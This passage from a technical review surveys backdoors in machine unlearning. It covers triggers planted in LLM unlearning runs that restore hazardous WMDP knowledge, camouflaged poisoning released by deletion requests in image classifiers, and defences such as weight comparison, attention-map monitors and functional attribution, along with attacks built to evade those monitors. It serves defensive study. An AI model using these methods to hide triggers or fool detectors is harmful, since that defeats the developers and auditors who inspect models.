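Knowledge recall is harder to interpret because the mask changed it both with and without the trigger. With the trigger, recall fell only to 40.77, while without it, recall rose from 24.42 to 32.85. The difference between the two conditions, which measures the trigger's own contribution, shrank from 31.10 points to 7.92. Most of the remaining 40.77 is therefore knowledge that the masked model reveals even without the trigger. Shang and colleagues attribute the change without the trigger to the role of sinks in normal processing. They don't explain why masking should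 bring back forgotten knowledge, or what causes the remaining difference of about eight points.

The masked tokens overlap with the trigger's tokens, so the mask may have worked by hiding the trigger rather than by disabling the sinks. The paper also doesn't report how the mask affects the original model. If masking the sinks also stopped that model from reciting the books, the drop to 0.14 would show only that exact recitation depends on the sinks, with or without a backdoor.

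Another experiment helps a little with the overlap. Adding a few irrelevant tokens to the prompt reduced verbatim recall to 1.41, although the model could still read the trigger. Small changes to the trigger's wording left recall at about 89. The trigger's presence is therefore not enough by itself, which fits the explanation based on sinks. The result would also fit a model that had merely learned to expect the trigger in a fixed setting.

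### Why there is something left to recover

A trigger can restore knowledge only if the unlearning run left that knowledge in the model. Most methods normally seem to leave it there, even when nobody has tampered with the run. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to read answers from the hidden layers of unlearned models, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. A model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a certain party, but the decoder read the correct year, 2005, from one of the model's later layers.

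Their mathematical argument shows how output and knowledge can come apart. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden vector R by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, which gives each possible next token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Suppose that W turns some direction v into a vector whose entries all equal λ. Moving R by an amount s along v then gives

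W(R + s·v) + b = (W·R + b) + s·λ·(1, 1, …, 1)

and the probabilities stay the same. The model can store an answer along v without any effect on what it writes. The argument proves that this is possible, while the decoder experiments suggest that something like it happens in practice.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes similar findings for RMU. In one experiment, further training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous knowledge. In another, researchers removed certain directions from the model's internal signals and raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, about the same as before unlearning (64.4%).

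A dishonest provider therefore only has to preserve a way of reaching the forgotten material, since an ordinary run may leave much of it in the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training the model against such decoders so that its hidden layers reveal less. On the news articles, after an attacker had retrained the model on part of the forget set, its verbatim recall was 61% lower than with a method designed to resist this kind of retraining. They didn't test it against a planted trigger, and a provider who controls the run could decline to use the method.

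### Does ordinary unlearning plant a trigger by accident?

Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning resembles a backdoor attack even when no one has tampered with it. The forget set acts as the poisoned data, and its words act as triggers. RMU, for example, trains the model to produce a meaningless vector when these words appear. If one of them appears in a harmless question, the model may do the same and answer incorrectly.

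The test used MMLU questions with one wrong answer replaced by the name of a virus that appears often in WMDP's forget set. This should make a question easier, if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B did score slightly higher, but the unlearned models did much worse. In the table, KL and MSE are two measures of how far the unlearned model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's.

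| Unlearning method | MMLU | MMLU with the virus's name | MMLU with the virus's name, after the noise defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 59.8 | Not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |

A single word took NPO with KL almost down to the level of guessing. Dang and colleagues explain such drops by assuming that the word adds random noise e, with variance η, to a hidden layer. If J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output f depends on that layer, then

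f(h + e) − f(h) ≈ J·e

and the output shifts at random, by an amount that grows with η. The explanation predicts that RMU should become more fragile as the developer increases the length c of the random vector, and their experiments bear this out.

Their defence, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise of its own during the unlearning run. The noise goes into the original model's hidden vectors for the retain set, which the new model is learning to imitate. The new model learns to tolerate small disturbances and should be less upset by a stray word from the forget set. If the added noise has variance ν, and the virus's name makes the model's loss k times as sensitive to disturbance, the chance that the defence cancels the word's effect is about

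1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + k))

With ν = η and k = 1, this comes to 0.35. More noise raises it, but never above one half, so the paper's claim that the effect holds "with high probability" is odd. Still, the defence may reduce damage that it fails to cancel, and the measured gains in the table are real. Scores on most other tests changed by less than a percentage point, and the hazardous knowledge returned only slightly. With RMU, accuracy on WMDP rose from 28.2% to 29.8%.

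The defence also has a drawback. Models trained with it relearned the forgotten material faster than other unlearned models when someone fine-tuned them on a few forget-set examples. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because a smoother model is easier to train.

This is a backdoor only in a loose sense. The trigger in Shang and colleagues' attack restores forgotten knowledge, whereas a forget-set word in a model unlearned without tampering spoils an answer unrelated to that knowledge. The defence addresses only the spoiled answers, and Dang and colleagues didn't test it on a rigged model. It couldn't stop a dishonest provider anyway, because the provider could leave out the noise.

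An attacker can still exploit the accidental effect. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers tied common, harmless words to unlearning behaviour, making a model perform worse on a wide range of prompts. A customer who finds that an unlearned model fails on certain words can't tell from this alone whether someone rigged the run.

### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, older models. Shang and colleagues' main results, including the masking test, rest on three 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. Dang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Reisizadeh and colleagues' example comes from a 7-billion-parameter model.

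The exception is Qwen-2.5-14B, which Shang and colleagues added to check that the attack wasn't limited to small models. With RMU, the trigger restored 77% of the biology score lost to unlearning, about the same as on Zephyr-7B. With NPO it restored 53%, twice the share on Zephyr-7B. The attack was easier to detect, though, because the rigged RMU model scored five points higher without the trigger than the normally unlearned one. Two models from different families can't establish a trend with size, but these results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

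No independent group appears to have repeated the study, on these models or on newer ones. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* still cites it as the example of triggered recovery in language models. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but its attacker sends malicious unlearning requests to corrupt the reasoning and the answer, not to recover forgotten knowledge. Shang and colleagues name larger, closed models as a next step. Outsiders can't rig an unlearning run on a closed model, so such a test would need the provider's cooperation.

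## Screening forget sets and deletion requests

Rigging an unlearning run takes a dishonest provider, but attackers can also exploit an honest one. Other people supply much of what goes into the run, including the training data, some of the examples to forget and the deletion requests. An attacker who controls some of these inputs can set up an attack that the provider completes by honouring a deletion request.

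Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. Triggers make these models choose a wrong label rather than bring back an erased concept, so the success rates below aren't estimates for image generators.

### How a deletion request releases hidden poison

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains camouflaged poisoning with a scenario like this one. A social media platform uses a classifier to sort pictures into safe and unsafe, and an attacker wants one indecent picture of a politician to pass as safe, but only in the week before an election. The attacker contributes poisoned samples, which push the classifier towards the wrong answer for that picture, and masking samples, which counteract them. The trained classifier therefore labels the picture unsafe. Shortly before the election, the attacker asks the platform to delete the masking samples, and the classifier then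 labels the picture safe.

A simple case shows why this works. Let a classifier give an image x the score f(x), let the label y be +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and let each training image add −y·f(x) to the loss. A poisoned image labelled +1 adds −f(x). A masking copy of the same image labelled −1 adds +f(x), so the pair contributes

−f(x) + f(x) = 0

and has no effect on training. If the platform deletes the masking copy, −f(x) remains, and training now raises the score as the attacker wanted. The unlearning hasn't failed. Its standard of success is a model retrained without the deleted records, and here that model is the poisoned one.

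The cancellation is exact only for this simple loss, and a platform could catch such pairs by searching for identical images with opposite labels. Di and colleagues therefore used correctly labelled images with changes too small for a person to notice. Among the CIFAR-10 runs where the poison worked, masking also worked in at least 70% for four network designs and in about 30% for two others. On two sets of larger photographs, the whole attack succeeded in roughly 20% to 38% of a small number of runs. An attacker who can test privately can improve those odds by trying repeatedly. With a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one success.

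*Hidden Poison* changes the label of one chosen picture, uses no trigger, and assumes that the attacker knows a good deal about the model. *ReVeil*, described earlier, plants a trigger without that knowledge. The table gives *ReVeil*'s attack success rate in percent, averaged over four kinds of trigger.

| Images | Poison without masking | Poison with masking | After deletion of the masking samples |
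|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes) | 99.06 | 17.89 | 99.31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.56 | 6.62 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 95.65 | 9.24 | 93.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 95.96 | 11.57 | 95.23 |

The deletion restored almost the whole backdoor. *ReVeil* tested only exact unlearning, which retrains the model on the remaining data. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) also tested approximate methods, which adjust the trained model instead. PUMA estimates how much each deleted example influenced the weights, while GBU uses gradients and needs only the data to be removed. The attacker in *UBA-Inf* trains a stand-in model on similar public data and uses it to design the masking samples.

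| Images | Before deletion | After full retraining | After PUMA | After GBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.94 | 100.00 | 80.44 | 83.60 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 29.42 | 100.00 | 81.51 | 89.01 |
| GTSRB | 22.15 | 99.89 | 81.46 | 80.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.57 | 92.26 | 71.72 | 64.26 |

Full retraining released the backdoor most completely. Small deletion requests can also release it, and on CIFAR-10, deleting 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough. Not every trigger was suitable. One that worked well on CIFAR-10 worked only about 5% of the time on traffic signs after deletion.

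### Requests with nothing wrong in them

Screening deletion requests for masking samples would miss the attack described in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), because the request contains only clean data. The attacker first poisons the training data with a weak signal spread over several classes, and this poison stays in the training set. Deleting selected clean examples then activates and strengthens the backdoor. Arazzi and colleagues also report that existing defences struggle to detect the attack.

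*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024) presents an attack that injects a backdoor through deletion requests. *ReVeil* describes a form of this attack that needs no poisoned training data, but the attacker has to query the model to work out which examples to delete and what the trigger should look like. Keeping the model private until release therefore gives a provider some protection.

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In *BadFU* (2025), one malicious client trains on backdoor and masking samples, then requests unlearning. This setting is harder to defend because the server normally can't inspect either set of samples.

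### Requests that waste computing time

An attacker may only want to make deletion expensive. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked certified unlearning, which guarantees mathematically that an unlearned model is almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. For any set T of possible models, the guarantee is

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

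and the same with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ make the guarantee strong.

The method answers each request with a quick, approximate correction and keeps a running limit β on the accumulated error. If X is the remaining data and Δθ the change in the weights, each deletion adds an amount proportional to

‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖X Δθ‖

The provider has to retrain from scratch when β passes a threshold. The attacker makes β reach that threshold sooner by contributing slightly altered examples whose removal requires a large change in the model's parameters, Δθ.

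In a test on two handwritten digits, the provider could normally answer 132 requests before retraining. Under attack it managed about 8. Full retraining takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a quick correction, so if k quick corrections come between retrainings, the average cost of a request is

(k + 1,000)/(k + 1)

quick corrections. That is about 8.5 for k = 132 and about 110 for k = 8.15, a thirteenfold increase. Across four datasets, the attack cut the interval by 67% to 94%. It worked nearly as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the provider's own.

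These were logistic regression models, far simpler than an image generator. Marchant and colleagues note that certified unlearning for deep networks was still out of reach. Methods that run for a fixed number of steps avoid this slow-down, but the same poisoned data might stop them from removing everything they should.

### What carries over to generative models

The closest evidence for generative models is the rigged language model in the previous section. Shang and colleagues assumed a dishonest provider, but an honest one that accepts a poisoned forget set from somebody else could run into a similar problem. Their triggers worked at the start of a text but failed in the middle or at the end, which suggests checking a language model's forget set for openings that recur across unrelated examples. A different attack might not have this limitation.

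A forget set can also do harm without hiding any knowledge. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites work in which attackers used common words in forget sets to degrade models. A check for rare or odd strings would miss these words.

Camouflage could in principle work on an image generator. A contributor might tie a nonsense word to birds in some captions and to unrelated pictures in others, then request deletion of the unrelated pictures to release the backdoor. But concept erasure doesn't normally remove individual records, so a film star's request to erase her likeness needn't supply any data that could release a backdoor. The risk is greater if the developer also retrains to honour deletion requests, or uses someone else's ready-made pictures and prompts for the erasure. The classifier results show that the mechanism works, but not whether a backdoor released this way would also survive concept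 erasure.

### Checking where data and requests come from

A provider can only investigate a deletion request if it knows who contributed what. It should record the contributor and date for each batch of training data and keep a fingerprint of each file. It can then check whether the data named in a request was in the training set, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Camouflage samples pass this check, so the provider can also look at everything else the same person supplied. For concept erasure, the simplest precaution is to write the forget set in-house.

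The studies of camouflage don't measure how much this record-keeping helps. It would expose an attacker who used one account for both the poison and the masking samples. Using two accounts would defeat it, and Marchant and colleagues point out that an attacker can create fake accounts.

### Checking the contents

A provider can filter the training data before anyone asks for a deletion. Huang and colleagues tested three filters for suspicious samples, and all three detected many more samples from an ordinary backdoor than from *UBA-Inf*. Two detected only about 10% of the *UBA-Inf* samples, and the third detected at most about 30%. For the two filters with reported attack results, enough poisoned samples remained for the attack to succeed more than 85% of the time after deletion.

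Other attacks leave even fewer signs for filters to detect. Di and colleagues found that their poisoned and masking samples had similar internal features, and they expect filters based on those features to fail. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack on unlearning that uses unusually informative but otherwise harmless examples. None of the passive detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests found them.

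The next opportunity is the deletion request itself. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, proposed two screens alongside a camouflage attack of their own. One measures how unsure the model is about each example in the request. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to label k, its uncertainty is

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + …)

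which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.9 when it spreads its bets evenly over ten labels. The other screen is for providers that use SISA, a system that divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each and lets the models vote. It measures how much these models disagree about the example.

Zhang and colleagues found the screens effective against their own attack. Huang and colleagues then tried them on *UBA-Inf*, setting the uncertainty screen to let 90% of clean examples through. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after the provider had deleted the examples that passed.

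| Images | Full retraining, no screen | Full retraining, uncertainty screen | SISA with 3 shards, disagreement screen | SISA with 5 shards, disagreement screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 73.20 | 92.09 | 90.99 |
| MNIST | 100.00 | 90.21 | 23.00 | 59.86 |
| GTSRB | 99.89 | 86.92 | 1.68 | 55.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 92.26 | 81.38 | 77.23 | 76.45 |

The disagreement screen nearly stopped the attack on traffic-sign data with three shards, but it was much weaker with five. It hardly helped on CIFAR-10. A provider can't tell from one kind of data how well the screen will work on another.

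Examining requests together might reveal more. The masking samples in Zhang and colleagues' attack all contain the trigger, so a provider that grouped several weeks of requests by visual similarity might notice it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by spreading the deletions over many small requests. One version of their attack used only 15 masking samples, too few to form a conspicuous group on a busy service. An attacker could also choose a trigger that is hard to see. Grouping by trigger can't expose Arazzi and colleagues' clean requests.

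### Comparing the model before and after

The provider should also retest the model after a deletion. Ordinary accuracy barely changes, so checking it isn't enough. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.26% before the *UBA-Inf* deletion and 93.48% after full retraining, while the trigger's success rate rose from 21.94% to 100%.

Backdoor scanners, which inspect a model for signs of a trigger, do better if the provider runs them after a deletion. Before the deletion, three scanners missed *UBA-Inf*, and the three detectors tested in *ReVeil* missed its backdoor once the attacker had added enough masking samples. After the deletion, scanners could detect *UBA-Inf* when it used a simple trigger, but all three missed a stealthier one. Huang and colleagues consider a scan after every request too slow to be practical. A provider could instead collect requests and scan once per batch, as long as requests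 don't wait too long.

A test that takes less work would use the deleted examples. If they contain the trigger, the new model should give many of them the same wrong label, while harmless examples should mostly keep their old labels or scatter across different ones. The idea follows from how camouflage works, but it still needs testing. It would miss the attack in *Hidden Poison*, which changes the model's answer for a picture outside the request, and would probably miss clean unlearning too.

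Repairing the model before the deletion gives little protection. On CIFAR-10, three repair methods reduced the trigger's success to between 5% and 15%, but a PUMA deletion then raised it to between 71% and 80%. Full retraining discards any earlier repair because it restarts from the poisoned data.

### Limiting the effect of one request

If no single request can change the model much, an attacker needs more samples and more deletions. SISA limits the effect of each request to some extent, since each example affects only one of the voting models. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of samples their attack needed grew exponentially with the number of shards. Even so, *UBA-Inf* succeeded 99.94% of the time on CIFAR-10 with five shards and no screen. Sharding also lowers accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 93.26% with a single model to 90.76% with three shards and 88.74% with five. More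 shards also weakened the disagreement screen, so a provider can't rely on the two defences to reinforce each other.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by adding noise during training. Liu and colleagues discuss it as protection against people who try to find out whose data a model contains, though it reduces performance somewhat. It might also weaken a deletion attack, but the basic guarantee covers only one record. If removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, removing m records can change it by up to e^(mε). With ε = 0.1 and 200 deleted images, the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is too large to be useful in practice.

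Similar measures slow the attack on computing time. Marchant and colleagues made their model less sensitive to individual examples by regularising it more heavily, which penalises large weights. On the two digits, the provider could then answer 512 poisoned requests between retrainings instead of 8, but accuracy under attack fell from 95.5% to 92.0%. They also discuss filtering out unusually influential examples, although some honest examples are influential too.

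A cap on deletions per account is easier to introduce, but an attacker with many accounts can get around this too. A strict cap would also delay people with a lot of data to remove.

### Keeping the old copy, and when to retrain

After a deletion, a provider can keep the previous model offline until the new one has passed its tests, so that it can revert if it finds a problem. The old copy is also useful as evidence, because in attacks such as *Injection, Attack and Erasure* the deletion removes traces of the backdoor.

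The case for keeping a rollback copy rests more on reasoning than on experiments, and camouflage limits the copy's value. The old model was trained on both the poison and the masking samples, so restoring it hides the backdoor again without removing it, and the next deletion could reactivate it. The old model also still reflects the data that the provider has just deleted on request.

Retraining has a similar limit. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers a provider that has found only some of the poisoned examples. Deleting those examples and retraining removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered examples planted the trigger again. An unlearning method designed for this situation removed 93.72%. Retraining is worthwhile only if the provider can also remove the remaining poisoned examples.

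This suggests that a provider who receives a suspicious deletion request should retrain without everything the contributor ever supplied, not just the examples named in the request. That removes both the poison and the masking samples if they came from one account. An attacker who split them between two accounts would defeat this rule as well, so a provider with a high-stakes model may prefer to retrain only on data from sources it trusts. Retraining a large image generator this way may be too expensive, and starting from an older, trusted release could be the only affordable alternative.

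### Screening without denying people their rights

Suppose a service receives 10,000 deletion requests a year, each for a single picture, and 200 of them belong to an attack. A screen that lets through 90% of honest examples would flag about 980 honest requests, and on the evidence above it might still let the attack succeed. Refusing all the flagged requests would deny hundreds of people their rights for little gain in security.

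European law also limits delay. Marchant and colleagues quote the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay", and draft guidance from the British data protection regulator that erasure may require retraining a model or deleting it. Lawyers still dispute how far the right to erasure extends to trained models. The slow-down attack exploits this obligation, since a provider that takes deletion seriously can't ignore requests because they require a lot of computation.

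A provider can reduce the conflict by responding to a flagged request with a safer way of deleting instead of a refusal. It can remove the pictures from its training archive promptly, hold back the new model until the tests finish, and leave out the rest of the contributor's data if the suspicion remains. The provider must keep the pictures long enough to run the comparison, so it needs a short, fixed deadline for that and should tell the person about it.

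## Inspecting a model for a trigger and removing it

Someone who downloads a finished model can't screen its training data. They have the weights, and the checks and repairs they can use depend on what else they can obtain.

| What the defender has | What they can do | Backdoors in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original release | Compare its weights with the download's | Erasure evasion |
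| The original release after the same erasure | Compare how often the target's name still works | Erasure evasion |
| The prompts that users type | Monitor activity inside the network | Erasure evasion and ordinary |
| A base language model and several clean fine-tuned copies | Read the trigger from the weights | Ordinary |
| Examples that the model handles normally | Test whether they explain a suspect answer | Ordinary |
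| The trigger | Train the model to ignore it | Ordinary |
| Harmless text | Teach it to the model and then remove it, which may remove the backdoor too | Ordinary |

An ordinary backdoor makes a model do something new, such as adding a logo to every picture. It doesn't have to survive erasure or restore an erased concept, so a defence that stops it may still fail against an erasure evasion backdoor.

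### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

If an uploader claims that a model is an unmodified copy, the defender can check the claim by comparing the files with the original's, since any difference disproves it. But many uploads are fine-tuned versions, whose weights differ for legitimate reasons, so the defender has to judge whether the differences look suspicious. The defender should do this before the erasure, which changes many of the same weights.

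Braun and colleagues compared backdoored models with the original using WeightWatcher, a tool that needs only the weights. It measures the size of each weight matrix and how that size is spread over different directions. The cross-attention variant deviated most from the original because its formula rewrites the key and value matrices in one step. The text-encoder and full-network variants are made through many small training updates, and they deviated much less. To tell whether a deviation indicates a backdoor, a defender would also need to know how far models fine-tuned without one deviate from the original.

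A simpler check for the text encoder is to compare its file with the public one. The two should match exactly if the uploader claims to have changed only the denoising network.

### A target that stays easy to produce

A developer can also use a clean copy as a baseline for the erasure, by applying the same erasure to the clean copy and the download and comparing how often the target's name still produces the target. The table shows Braun and colleagues' results for erased celebrities on Stable Diffusion 2.1, as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the celebrity.

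| Model | UCE: name | UCE: trigger | ESD: name | ESD: trigger | RECE: name | RECE: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Data variant | 3.1 | 15.6 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 75.1 |
| Text-encoder variant | 27.0 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Cross-attention variant | 2.0 | 61.3 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Full-network variant | 26.1 | 86.8 | 7.7 | 71.3 | 34.0 | 91.2 |

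After ESD, the celebrity's name still produced the celebrity's likeness 56.0% of the time in the model with the text-encoder backdoor, compared with 13.4% in the clean model. Braun and colleagues suggest that the poisoning had entangled the target with the trigger, and that elevated target accuracy after erasure may be a sign of such poisoning.

The sign is useful but unreliable. Five of the 12 poisoned models had target accuracy more than 10 points above the clean model's. In two of those five, including the one at 56.0%, the trigger no longer worked, so the sign indicated tampering but not a working backdoor. The sign was also absent in two models whose triggers still worked more than 60% of the time. In one of these, the full-network variant after ESD, the name worked less often than in the clean model.

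On version 1.4, target accuracy was not unusually high after Receler or AdvUnlearn. The celebrity's name produced the celebrity in at most 0.1% of images from any poisoned model, yet the full-network trigger still worked after both methods. Normal target accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is free of a backdoor. A developer should still reject a model whose target accuracy is unusually high, because the erasure has failed whether or not a backdoor is the cause.

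### Monitoring prompts in use

A developer without a clean copy can still watch what happens inside the network when people use it. In cross-attention, each word of a prompt has a map that shows how strongly it affects each region of the picture. The maps for "bird" and "beach" normally look different. In some backdoored models, the trigger dominates the whole prompt and makes all the maps look alike, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, explain. T2IShield, a detector from the same group, measures this in two ways. The simpler one calculates

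F = average over the words i of ‖M_i − M̄‖

where M_i is the map for word i and M̄ is the average of all the maps. If the maps are nearly identical, F is close to zero and the prompt is suspicious.

Braun and colleagues applied T2IShield to models with the full-network backdoor in their celebrity tests. It separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC (area under the curve) of about 90%. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one triggered and one clean prompt, T2IShield has about a 90% chance of giving the triggered prompt the more suspicious score. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

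### Why most alarms would be false

An AUC doesn't depend on how rare triggered prompts are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. The developer has to choose a score threshold for raising an alarm. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 90% allows a threshold that catches about 70% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. These two rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of T2IShield.

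Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 are triggered and 999,900 are clean. The detector flags 70 of the triggered prompts and 99,990 of the clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,430 is real. In general, if a share p of prompts is triggered, the detector catches a share t of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

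With t at 70%, f would have to fall to about 0.007% for even half the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold wouldn't achieve this, because under the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only one clean prompt in 10,000 catches only 3% of the triggered ones.

Counting alarms per account works much better. In 20 prompts, someone who types the trigger every time would set off about 14 alarms, and an ordinary user about two. If the developer investigates every account with at least 10 alarms in 20 prompts, it catches 98% of the accounts that use the trigger and wrongly flags about seven in a million of the others. Even if only one account in 10,000 uses the trigger, more than nine in ten of the investigated accounts would have used it. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, but an honest user who always writes the same unusual kind of prompt might set it off every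 time. An attacker could also stay below 10 alarms per account by spreading the prompts over many accounts.

### Backdoors that hide from the monitor

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to evade detectors like their own T2IShield. Its trigger is a grammatical pattern instead of a particular word, and its training discourages the unusual attention maps. Another detector, UFID, changes a few words in the prompt and checks whether the picture changes as much as it should. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector caught for Zhang and colleagues' attack and for two earlier attacks that Braun and colleagues adapted for their text-encoder and cross-attention variants.

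| Attack | T2IShield, first method | T2IShield, second method | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text-encoder attack | 88.75 | 78.75 | 64.25 |
| Earlier cross-attention attack | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Attack designed to avoid detection | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Original model, no attack | 9.64 | 6.34 | 15.42 |

The last row probably gives false-alarm rates. If so, the detectors flagged the new attack's triggered prompts less often than harmless ones, although the trigger worked 97.5% of the time. But this attack changes only the text encoder, so restoring the public encoder should remove the backdoor even if the developer hasn't detected it.

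The cross-attention attack avoided all three detectors, although it wasn't designed to. This is the kind of backdoor that comparing weights exposes most clearly. The monitor did well on the full-network variant, which leaves weak traces in the weights, so a developer who can run both checks should. These detection rates are for ordinary backdoors, and an attacker could combine the new attack's disguises with an erasure evasion backdoor.

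### Reading the trigger from a language model's weights

Most methods for finding an unknown trigger run the suspect model and search for inputs that make it misbehave. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that works without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect's base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

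Subtracting the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's gives the change ΔW in each matrix. Fine-tuning that taught the model to watch for a trigger should have changed how the early layers treat the trigger's tokens. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method therefore calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the vector that normally represents the token when it reaches that matrix, as measured on the trusted base model. A large σ(k) means that the change affects this token strongly.

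The raw scores are misleading because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across clean versions. Suppose a common word scores 9.0, with a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. A rare word that scores 3.0, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a z of 10 and becomes the top candidate for the trigger. In a test on three triggers, the corrected score found all of them and the raw score found none.

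The method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. The two models in that count, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and none of the main tests used a model with more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 100% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 65% on a 7-billion-parameter one, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

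Khilar also tested the method against attackers who know about it. When they kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases, and when they also disguised those layers, it succeeded in 10 of 12. Two other attacks defeated it. One moved the backdoor's traces beyond the layers that the method reads and disguised the layers before them, and the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. The other trained the model to keep the method's score low, and the method failed on all eight of the resulting models. In those models, the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

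Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs don't apply to attackers who have to plant the trigger by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

The backdoors in these tests made a model agree with wrong answers. An auditor who has a provider's original model could try the same subtraction on a suspected case of backdoored unlearning. But unlearning deliberately changes how the model treats words from the forget set, so those words might rank above the trigger. To correct for that, the auditor would probably need to compare the result with several unlearning runs on the same original model without a backdoor.

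### Checking whether normal examples explain an answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead starts from trusted examples, which the model is known to handle normally. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the suspect prompt, treating the model's own answer to that prompt as correct. The losses rise and fall together if the prompt and the examples depend on the same parts of the network, but not if the answer depends on a backdoor.

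For small changes with covariance matrix Σ, the link between the losses on two inputs, z and z′, is roughly

covariance ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A stealthy backdoor has to use directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers, or the developer would notice the damage. Its gradient therefore overlaps little with those of normal examples, and the covariance is close to zero.

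The table gives the AUC in percent on language models with ordinary backdoors, compared with the best of four detectors that look at activations.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fixed trigger | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fixed trigger | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2, trigger that depends on the meaning of the prompt | 76.1 | 98.2 |
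| Gemma 2, trained to hide from activation detectors | 91.0 | 100.0 |

The last model came from an adaptive attack that targeted activation detectors, so it doesn't show how functional attribution would fare against an attacker who trained a model to evade it. On image classifiers, the method's advantage depended on how much of the training data was poisoned. On a scale where 0.5 means a defence brings no benefit, it averaged 0.93 with 5% of the data poisoned but only 0.63 with 0.1%. The paper doesn't report a test on image generators.

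The method also takes far more computation than an activation detector, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on prompts flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. This would also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, suppose the second check confirmed 80% of the triggered prompts that reached it and only 1% of the clean ones. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, about one alarm in 19 would be real, instead of one in 1,430.

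### Removing a trigger that the developer has found

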